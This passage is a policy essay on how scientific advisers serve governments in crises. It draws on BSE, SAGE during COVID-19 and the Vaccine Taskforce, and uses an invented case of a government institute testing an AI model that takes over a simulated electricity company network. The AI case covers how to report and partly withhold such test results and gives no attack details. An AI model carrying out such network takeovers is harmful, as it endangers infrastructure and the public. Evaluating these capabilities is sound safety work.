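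Birch's exception is still convincing in a narrower form. If there is no time for questions and almost everyone would agree about which outcome is worse, a recommendation takes little power away from voters, and many people could die if advisers withhold it. Advisers should set out the main alternatives alongside the recommendation. As Birch also proposes, they should tell ministers what circumstances would make them seriously regret taking the advice. Ministers can then decide whether to accept that risk, and answer for the decision themselves.

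### An invented example: a model that can attack a power company

Suppose a government institute tests an unreleased AI model on a simulation of an electricity company's computer network. Nobody is defending the network, and the model takes control of it without human help in 6 out of 20 attempts. The developer plans to release the model in ten days. A minister asks the institute whether the model could do the same to a real company.

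| Role | Statement | What ministers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | "Our paper describes the test and the results. It also explains how these attacks work." | Everything, including whether the result has any bearing on the release |
| Science arbiter | "Probably, if the company's defences are weak. The model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts on an undefended network. We have not tested it against a working security team." | Whether the danger calls for action, and what the possible actions are |
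| Issue advocate | "The government should press the developer to delay the release until electricity companies have fixed the weaknesses that the model exploited." | Whether to accept one proposal, with no alternatives to compare it with |
| Honest broker | "You could warn electricity companies and let the release go ahead, ask the developer to begin with vetted security firms, or ask for a delay. A warning alone leaves ten days for repairs. Limited access helps defenders, but only if the vetting works. A delay allows the most time for repairs, but defenders would have to wait for the model too." | How much risk to accept, and which option to choose |

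The science arbiter answers the minister's question accurately, but the minister has to decide about the release. The honest broker is more useful here, because people disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits of a new model, and nobody yet knows how well it would work against real defenders.

An official who announced that "the tests show this model is unsafe to release" would be a stealth advocate. The tests measured how often the model succeeded, and whether that rate makes it unsafe to release depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. A company scientist who announced that the tests showed the model was safe would also be a stealth advocate, and would have a financial interest as well.

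The figure of 6 out of 20 may also depend on which error the tester considers worse. Suppose that in three of the other 14 attempts the model reached the control system but stopped before taking it over. A tester who mainly feared missing a danger might count these as successes and report 9 out of 20, while one who mainly feared a false alarm would report 6. The adviser should give the minister both figures and explain why they differ.

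On these facts, the institute should not give heavy advice. It has no good reason to believe a delay is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and ministers have ten days to ask questions. Its duty would change if thieves stole the model and began using it to attack power companies, and disconnecting certain control systems within hours were the only known way to prevent a long national blackout. The institute should then tell ministers to have the systems disconnected, and warn them what harm the disconnection would do if the reports of the attack proved false.

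## Setting rules on openness before a crisis

Once an emergency begins, ministers, advisers and the industry under suspicion all have reasons to keep scientific advice private, so a government needs to decide beforehand what it will publish and when. British governments recorded many lessons about openness from BSE, but in 2020 SAGE still began its work on COVID-19 in secret.

### How a cautious report became a reassurance

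In April 1988 ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on what BSE meant for animal and human health. Scientists suspected that cattle had caught the disease from feed containing the remains of other ruminants, and the government banned such feed that July. Southwood's group had little other evidence. BSE resembled scrapie, a brain disease that had been in British sheep for more than two centuries without any sign of harming people, so the group thought BSE would probably behave the same way.

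Ministers received the report on 9 February 1989. A week later, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told MPs that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". This was true, but it was weak reassurance because diseases of this kind can take many years to produce symptoms in people, and vets had identified BSE less than three years earlier.

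The government published the report on 27 February and, according to Hansard, told the House of Lords its main conclusion, that the risk to humans "appears remote". The working party had attached conditions to that conclusion. It wanted suspect cattle destroyed, medicines regulators to look at products made from cattle, and baby-food makers to leave out offal. It also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong, and that complete reassurance might not be possible for a decade or more.

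Ministers kept repeating the conclusion, often without the warning. On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but had no symptoms yet. Farmers could only report animals with symptoms, so these cattle were still being used for food. Thompson replied only that the Southwood report had found it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health (Hansard, 1989).

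In June the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced a ban on using certain cattle offals in human food. This went further than Southwood had recommended and probably saved lives. But MacGregor reminded MPs that the working party thought the risk remote, and he called the ban "a matter of extreme prudence" (Hansard 1989). An abattoir worker who heard this could reasonably conclude that it didn't matter much if some of the offal got through.

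Southwood was still worried about infection through injections. In a private letter of 5 July 1989, he wrote that he had the danger of injections "very much in mind", according to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989*. Manufacturers used serum from cattle in a range of vaccines and other medicines until 1991. The letter shows that "remote" was a poor summary of his view of the risk across all cattle products, although it does not show that he had secretly changed his mind about beef.

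In May 1990 vets reported a similar disease in a domestic cat, which weakened the comparison with scrapie, a disease not known to infect cats. Ministers kept reassuring the public, and that month John Gummer, then agriculture minister, fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020) puts the number of UK deaths at 178. The European Union banned British beef and did not fully lift the ban until 2006, and farmers lost about 4.4 million cattle to slaughter.

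Southwood's report, including its warning, was public for seven of those years, but this did not stop ministers from misusing the advice. It would have helped more to put the warning in the same sentence as the conclusion, and to make one member of the working party responsible for correcting ministers who quoted the conclusion without the warning.

### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The official inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote, and were so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry considered a mistake. When ministers announced the link to human disease, people felt betrayed and became less willing to believe later official statements about risk.

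The inquiry also criticised officials for restricting information about the new disease in the first half of 1987, even within the government's own veterinary service. Vets who don't know about a disease are unlikely to report it, so the restriction made it harder for the government to learn how far BSE had spread.

The inquiry's criticism of how officials handled Southwood's report may be its most useful for anyone who designs an advisory system. The working party had given a provisional opinion based on very little evidence, but officials and ministers came to treat it as established science. They did not properly review the report's reasoning when they received it. A reviewer might have asked, for example, why offal that was unsuitable for babies was acceptable for a five-year-old. In the Commons debate on the inquiry's findings (Hansard, 2001), one speaker added that the official line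 had not recognised that other views might be valid, and that poor communication between departments had delayed action.

Phillips concluded that the government should trust the public to respond rationally to openness, and that advisory committees should publish their reasoning as well as their advice. The fear of panic had some basis, since beef sales collapsed in 1996. But by then people were reacting both to the danger and to years of reassurance, so nobody can say how they would have responded to an honest account of the uncertainty in 1989.

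### The reforms

Some of the reforms came before Phillips reported, because the announcement of 1996 had already done so much damage. The main ones were:

- **Guidelines on scientific advice.** Robert May, then GCSA, issued these in 1997 and revised them in 2000. They told departments to consult widely and early, and to publish the advice and the evidence behind it.
- **The Food Standards Agency.** This opened in April 2000 and took over food safety from a ministry that also looked after farmers' interests. The law allows the agency to publish its advice to ministers.
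- **A code of practice for scientific advisory committees.** The government issued this in 2001. It covers the publication of minutes, members' declarations of interests and the reporting of disagreement.
- **Chief advisers who explain their advice in public.** Phillips wanted people to be able to see that the chief medical officer and the GCSA were giving objective advice, independent of the government.

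These rules suited standing committees, which meet a few times a year and have time to prepare minutes. SAGE held back its minutes until an emergency was over, which did little harm when the emergency lasted a few weeks. It had met no more than five times in most earlier crises, but by December 2020 it had met more than 70 times on COVID-19.

### What happened in 2020

The government kept SAGE's membership private until May 2020, even as ministers cited "the science" when telling people to stay at home. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told MPs that this was for security and to protect members from undue influence. Officials had had a similar concern during the volcanic ash emergency of 2010, when they worried that airlines would lobby the scientists. But the government had named the members of its BSE committees from the start. SAGE members told Sasse and colleagues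 that they saw no overwhelming reason for the secrecy and thought it undermined their advice.

SAGE's minutes and papers took longer to come out. Leading scientists complained in letters to The Times and The Lancet. On 29 May the Government Office for Science promised to publish all past documents, and to publish future ones within a month of each meeting. It released the minutes of the first 34 meetings, and by December it had met the one-month target for about three-quarters of them.

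The delay hurt the government as well as the public. In March 2020 some advisers' interviews had given the impression that ministers wanted most people to catch the virus and become immune. SAGE had barely discussed the idea, according to its minutes, but nobody outside could check. Government sources also said that people would tire of restrictions if a lockdown began too early. The committee's behavioural scientists had never discussed this "behavioural fatigue", and one of them said they would not have endorsed it. Had the minutes been public, a journalist could have found that out in an afternoon. (SAGE also made scientific errors that spring, which outside experts could have challenged sooner.)

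On 11 May the education department announced that some pupils would return to school from 1 June, but it published no evidence for the plan. Teachers and parents suspected that the evidence did not support it, and the government eventually abandoned much of the plan. In Denmark the infectious diseases agency first published a model of the effects of reopening, and the teaching unions used it to negotiate safety rules. The comparison comes from one of Sasse and colleagues' interviewees, and Danish unions may have trusted their government more to begin with, but it suggests that publishing evidence before a dispute is much easier than winning back people who think someone is hiding it.

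By autumn SAGE was publishing regularly, and ministers and scientists began to argue over the timing. The minutes of 21 September, which recorded SAGE's support for the short lockdown that ministers rejected, came out three weeks after the meeting. This was immediately after the prime minister had announced a system of regional restrictions, and the minutes dominated the news. Ministers complained, and SAGE members replied that ministers had agreed to prompt publication and then stalled. The rule was partly to blame, because "within a month" left room to choose the day, and officials were asking the decision-makers who had received the advice for permission to release it. With a fixed interval, such as ten days after each meeting, neither side could have influenced the date.

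The public could also see only the scientific side of the decision. Ministers apparently rejected the short lockdown because of its cost to the economy, but they published no economic analysis. The Treasury said in October that it would publish some, and then in November that none existed. Publishing only the scientific advice made ministers appear to be ignoring the evidence, when they may have had a respectable reason that they never set out.

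### The case for confidentiality

Confidentiality has benefits, but most of them justify less secrecy than governments tend to want. The best argument for it is that it can help scientists speak candidly. They change their minds during meetings, and some would keep a half-formed worry to themselves if a newspaper might print it beside their name. That is a good reason to keep names and verbatim discussion out of the minutes, but a weak reason to withhold the committee's conclusions. Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee candour. Some of the people Sasse and colleagues interviewed wondered whether SAGE members had softened their private advice to suit ministers, who would read it whether or not it was published.

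Early release can also cause confusion. If SAGE's view on closing schools came out before ministers had decided, some head teachers might close their schools at once while others waited. Delaying publication by several days would prevent this. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, was understandably reluctant to publish work that other scientists had not yet reviewed, but ministers were already acting on that work, and publishing it as a draft is one of the quickest ways to get it reviewed.

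Security crises are different because some information stays dangerous for years. The UK government's 2024 SAGE guidance allows for this by letting the Government Office for Science set up a separate group of security-cleared experts whose conclusions stay unpublished. This is sensible for an event like a nerve agent attack. The government could still announce that the group exists and who chairs it, so that Parliament knows whom to question.

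Some members may also need protection from lobbying or threats. A government can withhold one person's name for a stated reason and publish the other members' names and interests. Keeping the whole list secret also protects those at risk, but it makes every member look suspect.

It is therefore better to publish conclusions by default and keep the discussion that led to them confidential. The current guidance mostly follows this approach, but it still lets officials redact material because it concerns the development of policy. Almost any advice to a minister concerns policy development, so a nervous government could use that exemption to return to the practice of early 2020.

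### A rule for AI test results

AI testers have a stronger case for secrecy than most of SAGE's scientists did, because an account of how a model broke into a network may help someone repeat the attack. But hazardous detail is usually only part of a test report. For every test that informs advice to ministers, the government should publish the question, the conclusion, the testers' confidence in it and any dissent, and withhold only what would help someone cause harm. The findings from the invented test, in which a model attacks a simulated electricity company, would be divided as follows.

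| Part of the result | Content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the model take control of a real electricity company's network? | Publish |
| Conclusion | Probably, if the company's defences are weak. It succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts on an undefended simulation. | Publish |
| Confidence | Low for a well-defended company, because nobody has tested the model against a working security team. | Publish |
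| Dissent | One tester counts 9 successes, because in three more attempts the model reached the control system and stopped. | Publish |
| Hazardous detail | The flaws that the model exploited, the commands it used and the instructions that led it to attack. | Withhold from the public, but give to cleared reviewers and to the companies that must repair the flaws |

Sometimes publishing even the conclusion is dangerous for a while. If a model has found a flaw in equipment that many power stations use, a public statement could prompt attackers to look for it before engineers have repaired it. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix them before publishing. A testing institute could do the same, provided it sets the publication date when it decides to delay.

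A security-cleared expert from outside the testing team could decide what counts as hazardous, and could also confirm that the withheld pages support the published conclusion. The minister and the developer should not decide what is hazardous, because both may find a result embarrassing. Commercial embarrassment should not count as a hazard. The government needs to agree these rules with the developer before the test, since a company that has just seen a bad result has a strong reason to argue about the terms. A written duty to publish would also make it harder for an agency to stop publishing, as the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had done by November 2026.

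Each published result should name the model version and give a date for reviewing the conclusion. Testers should review it sooner if the developer gives the model new tools or someone finds a way around its safeguards. A finding that a model is "unlikely" to manage an attack may go out of date within months, and a minister could still be quoting it a year later.

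## Choosing the experts and testing their assumptions

SAGE's published minutes record its assumptions about COVID-19 from its first meeting on 22 January 2020 to the lockdown of 23 March. Several of them turned out to be wrong, and the official inquiry and the government's science office disagree about why.

### Who attended

*Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes* (2020) names 18 experts who attended the first meeting. Ten worked for British public bodies, and the other eight included two epidemic modellers, several specialists in infectious disease and a psychologist.

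The list of experts changed with the subject. *SAGE 3 minutes* (2020) lists nine experts at a teleconference on travel restrictions on 3 February. Six were government scientists and the other three were all modellers, two of them from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The group was reasonable for a question about travel, but at the same meeting it also adopted a lower estimate of how fast the virus was spreading, which SAGE kept for weeks.

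By 13 March the committee had 23 named experts, including more modellers, several behavioural scientists and the head of the Office for National Statistics. But a committee with many disciplines can still depend on a few people for its most important figures. Among the regular attendees, the Foreign Office's chief scientific adviser was an astrophysicist and the transport department's was an engineer. They could ask how the modellers had reached a figure but could not produce an alternative themselves.

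None of the published lists from 25 February to 23 March names anyone from a local public health team, although officials removed a few names. Such a person could have helped with contact tracing. On 18 February SAGE heard that Public Health England could cope with only five new cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts, and that modelling suggested this might be raised to 50 cases. SAGE concluded that tracing would stop being useful once the virus was spreading steadily in the UK (*SAGE 8 minutes* (2020)). Someone who ran a local team might have asked how many more tracers councils could recruit.

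### Planning for influenza

Governments plan for emergencies with a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible case that is not a forecast. On 22 January, SAGE thought the data from China were too poor to make a reliable one. Six days later, according to *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020), SAGE asked the health department to build one from the existing plans for pandemic influenza, using a reproduction number of 2.5, which means that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average.

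SAGE kept the influenza assumptions on 4 February "in the absence of more reliable data", and again a week later. This was a sensible start, because hospitals needed figures to plan with. Using them did not make SAGE complacent about deaths. In the worst case it agreed on 27 February, 80% of the population would be infected and 1% of those infected would die (*SAGE 11 minutes* (2020)), which is more than half a million deaths in a country of 67 million.

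The influenza plans were a poor guide to how fast COVID-19 would spread and whether anyone could stop it. The SAGE secretariat's table, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2025), gives no reproduction number or doubling time for influenza. The UK's 2011 influenza strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading. That assumption is more plausible for influenza, which according to the table produces symptoms one to three days after infection. COVID-19 took four or five days on average, which gave contact tracers more time to find people.

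On 11 February SAGE decided that it would discuss the virus's key variables again only if significant new data arrived, and that its modelling group, SPI-M, would advise (*Sixth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 11 February 2020* (2020)). This saved time in crowded meetings, but it left the modellers to judge when their own estimates should be reviewed.

### Infection without symptoms

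On 22 January SAGE had no evidence on whether people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. By its 28 January meeting it had "limited evidence" of transmission without symptoms, but early indications implied that some was occurring. When Patrick Vallance, the GCSA, briefed COBR on that SAGE meeting, the COBR minutes recorded only the "limited evidence". The minutes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), are a summary, so Vallance may have said more. But a minister who read them could easily have taken "limited evidence" to mean that such transmission was rare.

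SAGE changed its wording to "cannot be ruled out" on 4 February 2020, and the secretariat still used that phrase in its comparison table of 26 February. Britain had little evidence of its own to settle the matter. SAGE had advised against testing people without symptoms because nobody could be sure what a negative result meant, and *SAGE 4 minutes* (2020) notes that the UK had not yet swabbed people returning from China. As late as 16 March, SAGE described the ratio of asymptomatic to symptomatic cases as the "central unknown question".

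The answer mattered because the measures that SAGE was considering started when people developed symptoms. Suppose half of all infections came from people who did not yet feel ill. Even if everyone isolated as soon as they began to cough, a reproduction number of 2.5 would fall only to 1.25, and the epidemic would keep growing. When experts cannot settle a question like this, they should tell ministers whether the plan would work under each answer.

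### The belief that the peak could be managed

On 25 February SAGE considered evidence from Hong Kong, Wuhan and Singapore that social distancing and school closures could cut the reproduction number by 50% to 60%, to about 1. New infections stay level when that number is 1 and fall when it is lower. Yet *SAGE 10 minutes* (2020) records SAGE's conclusion that any combination of measures would "slow but not halt" an epidemic. Two days later SAGE thought measures could change the height or timing of the peak, but probably not the total number of infections.

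SAGE therefore looked for measures that would produce a lower and later peak. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, starting within one to two weeks, and shielding older and vulnerable people about two weeks after that. It thought preventing people from mixing in public places, including restaurants and bars, would have an effect but would be "very difficult to implement" (*SAGE 13 minutes* (2020)). That was partly a judgement about what a government could get people to do, and ministers were better placed to make it. Fifteen days after the meeting, the prime minister told restaurants and bars to close.

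On 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) calls a second peak a "near certainty" in countries such as China once they relaxed their measures. The UK did have a second wave, but China had no national wave on that scale until it abandoned its zero-COVID policy in late 2022. Even if a second peak comes, delaying infections has great value if doctors have better treatments or a vaccine by then, and the UK began vaccinating people in December 2020. The worst case that SAGE took from influenza planning did not assume better treatments or a vaccine.

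### How the advice changed in mid-March

SAGE learned on 13 March that its modellers were using data five to seven days old and that the UK had more cases than the group had thought. Two versions of the minutes survive. The published version says that the UK "may" be further ahead on the epidemic curve and that household isolation should begin "soon". *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2023), which the Inquiry released, says that "we are further ahead" and that household isolation should begin "as soon as practical". It is unclear which version came first, but a minister could reasonably have acted faster on the firmer one.

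Three days later SAGE changed its advice and wanted additional social distancing "as soon as possible", because it now had clear figures for intensive care capacity and more data on cases (*SAGE 16 minutes* (2020)). On 10 March it had put the total number of UK cases as high as 5,000 to 10,000 (*SAGE 14 minutes* (2020)). On 16 March it thought there might be that many new cases every day, though this estimate was very uncertain.

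On 16 March the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. On 18 March SAGE advised closing schools, which it had previously considered one of the less effective measures. It also estimated that the UK was two to four weeks behind Italy, down from its 10 March estimate of four to five weeks (*SAGE 17 minutes* (2020)). Lockdown followed on 23 March.

### What a wrong doubling time does

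If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). Suppose there are 1,000 new infections a day and ministers wait a week. The daily number will rise to about 2,200 if infections double every six days, and to about 5,000 if they double every three.

SAGE used both fast and slow estimates during these two months.

| Meeting | Doubling time | Growth in a seven-day delay |
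|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 3 to 4 days (China) | 3.4 to 5.0 times |
| 3 February | 4 to 5 days (China) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| 11 February | 4 to 5 days, unchanged | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| 16 March | 5 to 6 days (UK cases) | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| 18 March | 5 to 7 days (UK) | 2.0 to 2.6 times |
| 23 March | 3 to 4 days (UK intensive care patients) | 3.4 to 5.0 times |

The final figure, from *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), is for patients in intensive care. In a steadily growing epidemic, the number of these patients doubles at the same rate as infections, but later. Wider testing in hospitals can make the growth look faster than it is. The figure is therefore good evidence that infections had been doubling faster than every seven days, but it doesn't prove that they had been doubling every three.

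The difference would have upset SAGE's timetable. On 10 March it proposed isolating whole households and shielding vulnerable people once the UK had had between 100 and 300 intensive care cases. It expected this to happen one to three weeks after the first measure, isolating people with symptoms, which was to begin at 100 cases. Going from 100 cases to 300 takes about nine and a half days if cases double every six days, but less than five if they double every three. Because SAGE's data were up to a week old, the UK might have passed 300 cases before SAGE knew it had reached 100.

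### The Inquiry's findings and the estimate of 23,000 deaths

In its July 2024 Module 1 report on the years before the pandemic, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, and that groupthink had often weakened the advice. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and few people had a reason to ask what a different virus would require.

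The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report, published on 20 November 2025, covers decisions during the pandemic. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme pace. But the Inquiry criticised SAGE for recruiting experts through existing networks, and called for open recruitment. It also found that ministers had limited the value of SAGE's advice by failing to state clear objectives.

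The Inquiry's best-known finding is that lockdown should have begun a week earlier, on 16 March. It cites modelling in which this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, or slightly under half of the first-wave total. Critics have raised several objections:

- People were already staying at home. On the weekend before lockdown, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs was down by 80% to 90%. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, estimated from daily deaths that infections had begun to fall before lockdown.
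- Nobody knows how well people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March, when far fewer had died.
- The estimate stops on 1 July. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn.
- Ministers did not have the model's later data. The estimate shows what an earlier lockdown might have achieved, which is a separate question from whether ministers should have known.

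The first objection is the most serious, but it applies mainly to compulsory measures. If voluntary distancing was enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, asking people to distance themselves a week earlier would also have saved many lives. The Inquiry thinks that earlier advisory restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The third objection is weaker than it looks, because some people who escaped infection in the spring would have been vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. The figure of 23,000 depends heavily on one reconstruction of events, but a less precise estimate would still support the conclusion that a week's delay led to thousands of deaths.

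### Groupthink, poor data or the wrong question

The Government Office for Science defended SAGE in its closing submission to the Inquiry. The committee met 105 times in about two years, and the government has published the names of 150 participants. Many of them described robust debate. The office denied that writing consensus statements had required anyone to suppress dissent, and it warned against judging early advice by what scientists learned later.

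The office also offered a different explanation of what went wrong, which was poor data. Advice improved as the data did, so the office thought the Inquiry should ask what better testing and surveillance would have changed. South Korea could trace contacts vigorously from early on, while SAGE had to estimate the size of the British epidemic partly from intensive care patients.

Poor data explain some of the mistakes well. SAGE raised its estimate of the number of infections as soon as better figures arrived, which a closed-minded committee would be unlikely to do. Poor data explain the error over the doubling time less well, because SAGE had an estimate of a short doubling time in January, replaced it with a longer one and did not return to the shorter one until 23 March.

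Narrow questions also played a part. On 27 February SAGE observed that the best shape for the epidemic curve depended on the priorities of different sectors and organisations, which meant that somebody had to choose an aim. By 16 March it was working to keep demand within the NHS's capacity. If ministers had asked early on what it would take to keep the reproduction number below 1, the modellers would have had to consider suppression seriously.

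SAGE's belief that measures could not halt the epidemic is the best evidence for groupthink. The group had evidence from Asia that they could, and new British data would not have settled whether the British government could do something similar. When everyone agreed, the chairs should have asked someone to argue the opposite case, even though unanimity does not prove groupthink, since people also agree when the evidence is good.

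The Government Office for Science called transparency the best protection against groupthink. It is probably right, but when SAGE most needed that protection, its minutes were still secret, so an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, for example, could not correct them.

### Four remedies

Open recruitment brings in people the organisers do not already know. It would be most useful for filling particular gaps, such as experience of running a contact-tracing team. On its own it does little to correct shared assumptions, because applicants trained in the same tradition may all start from the same model.

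A challenge group tests the assumptions directly. The Inquiry recommended in 2024 that governments use outside "red teams" to question their emergency planning. In February 2020 such a group could have used SAGE's evidence from Asia to make the strongest case for suppression. It would have needed the same data as SAGE, a deadline of a few days and the right to put its conclusions to ministers. The members of a challenge group should change from time to time, because officials soon learn to discount people who always object.

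Independent second models are hard to arrange. SAGE already drew on modellers at Imperial College, Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, but agreement between teams adds little if they all start from the same doubling time. A second team should estimate the important inputs for itself, and even a rough check can help. If each person infects R others after an average of G days, infections double in roughly G × ln 2 / ln R days. SAGE's February figures, with R at 2.5 and G at six to seven days, give a doubling time of about four and a half to five and a half days. This would have cast doubt on an estimate of seven days, though it would not have revealed a doubling time of three.

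Recording dissent takes very little effort. Under its guidance, SAGE is already meant to report disagreement, and it could also record in its minutes what evidence would change the majority's mind. A chair can then reopen the question when that evidence appears. For example, on 13 March SAGE could have written that it would reconsider its view of second peaks if China relaxed its measures and infections stayed low for two months.

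### What the government accepted

The UK Government (2026) responded to the Module 2 report on 25 March 2026 and said it broadly agreed with the recommendations. Its commitments on SAGE were more cautious than the Inquiry's proposals.

The Inquiry wanted a register of experts that the government would refresh regularly through open calls. The Government Office for Science already keeps a register, and it promised to revise its selection process during 2026 and to recruit from a wider range of disciplines, institutions and backgrounds. But open calls are only a "longer-term ambition", because officials worry about having to assess many applicants. That concern is a fair reason not to advertise every role, but it doesn't justify delaying a small open call for a field that the register lacks, which the government's response mentions as an option.

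The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be able to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency, and the GCSA can make them full participants. By 2027 the office will also revise its terms for participants and write guidance on when to compensate their employers. Compensation affects who can serve, since a small university may be unable to spare someone for months without it.

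The government promised to release SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but left it to "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of doing so. The promise is less definite than the one-month target of 2020, and it weakens the protection against groupthink that the Government Office for Science had recommended to the Inquiry.

### Selecting an AI panel

A government that appoints a panel on AI risks should first list the assumptions the advice will depend on, then look for competent people who disagree about them. For a panel on models that can carry out cyberattacks, the list might begin like this.

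| Assumption | Who might question it |
|---|---|
| The models' ability to attack networks doubles every eight months | A forecaster who measures progress with different tests |
| A model that succeeds on a simulated network would succeed on a real one | An engineer who defends an electricity company's network |
| The developer's safeguards will hold after release | An outside researcher who specialises in breaking them |
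| The developer has reported every relevant incident | An accident investigator from aviation or nuclear power |

The first assumption raises the same problem SAGE had with doubling times. Over a year, an AI ability that doubles every eight months grows to 2.8 times its starting level, while one that doubles every four months grows to eight times. A panel whose members all rely on the same tests may not notice which rate is the real one.

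Officials can ask each candidate to answer such questions in writing, with a probability and a reason, before the first meeting. They should check competence first, so that they don't appoint someone with a weak argument merely because it is unusual. They should also limit how many members have worked for the same company or depend on the same funder, since colleagues tend to learn the same assumptions.

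The published list of members should make those connections plain. SAGE's list for 18 March 2020 gives an employer for almost every expert, but it describes Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, only as "Data scientist". If he were on a panel about AI, the public would most need to know that he ran an AI company, and that description would leave it out.

If the written answers show that the members began with very different probabilities, and they all give the same one after three meetings, the chair should ask what evidence changed their minds. If nobody can name any, the chair should send the question to a second team before the advice goes to ministers.

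## Bringing private-sector specialists into government

SAGE could tell ministers how much a vaccine would help, but it had no money to buy one and no authority to negotiate with drug companies. In April 2020 the UK government created the Vaccine Taskforce to do both. Unlike an advisory committee, whose job is done once ministers understand the evidence and their options, the taskforce was an operational body whose success depended mainly on obtaining a vaccine.

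### From advisory board to taskforce

The taskforce began as a small team of civil servants in the business department, BEIS. According to *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2024), they knew little about the pharmaceutical industry. Patrick Vallance, the GCSA, therefore set up a board of academics and industry experts, who advised the team by video call every two weeks. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had invested in new medicines for 30 years, joined the board that April.

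She and Vallance came to think that people from industry should help run the work. In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked her to chair the taskforce. She accepted on condition that she would report directly to him, have a dedicated budget and serve for six months. BEIS's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020 Achievements and Future Strategy* (2020) lists the three objectives he set: to get promising vaccines for the UK as quickly as possible, to provide for international distribution, and to prepare the country for future pandemics.

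Bingham found that officials had hired a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the field. She gave the job to a team of industry experts under her deputy, Clive Dix. An advisory board could have criticised the consultants' report but could not have taken over their work.

By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). The specialists outlined each deal and a team of negotiators settled the legal terms, but only ministers could commit large sums. A panel of four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, approved every vaccine contract. The business department also shortened its investment committee's process from four weeks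 to between seven and nine days.

Ministers and departments could still turn the taskforce down, and Bingham's access to the prime minister did not give her a veto over other departments. In June 2020 the taskforce provisionally agreed to buy a million doses of an AstraZeneca antibody treatment for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, but the health department later decided not to buy any. Bingham still considers this a serious mistake and says she does not know who made the decision.

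### Screening and buying

The taskforce started with about 190 vaccines in development around the world. It discarded any that could not begin clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It then reduced the list to 23 by considering what kind of immunity each might provide and whether the company could deliver the vaccine. The specialists checked 12 of these in detail, including the trial data and the plans for manufacturing at scale.

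These checks changed which vaccines the taskforce chose. When Bingham arrived, officials expected to back a vaccine from Imperial College London. Johnson had also told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it. But the specialists doubted that anyone could make the Imperial vaccine in large quantities, and the taskforce left it out.

The National Audit Office pointed out that the taskforce had not scored the candidates on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers had to decide as information arrived. This was a fair reason not to wait to rank all the candidates together, but the specialists could still have answered the same few questions about each one in writing.

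The taskforce also wanted several types of vaccine. Messenger RNA (mRNA) and viral-vector vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making part of the virus, were quick to design but had little or no record of regulatory approval. Vaccines made from proteins or inactivated virus had a long record but took longer to develop. The seven vaccines it chose covered all four types.

| Vaccine | Type | Doses agreed by 8 December 2020 | UK approval | What happened to the order |
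|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | 2 December 2020 | In use from December 2020; UK ordered more |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 million | 30 December 2020 | In use from January 2021; about half donated |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | 8 January 2021 | In use from April 2021; UK ordered more |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | 28 May 2021 | Cut to 20 million, all donated |
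| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | 3 February 2022 | Cut to between 1 and 16 million |
| Valneva | Inactivated virus | 60 million | 14 April 2022 | Cancelled in September 2021 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 60 million | 21 December 2022 | Cut to 7.5 million |

By 8 December 2020 the government had signed contracts for five of these vaccines, covering 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The Janssen and Sanofi-GSK deals were not yet binding, but would bring the total to 357 million doses and £3.7 billion. The government had agreed to pay £914 million upfront, before the regulator had approved any of the vaccines. Only one contract offered a full refund if the vaccine was not approved, and two offered no refund. In four of the five, the government also accepted unlimited liability for successful claims against the company over side effects.

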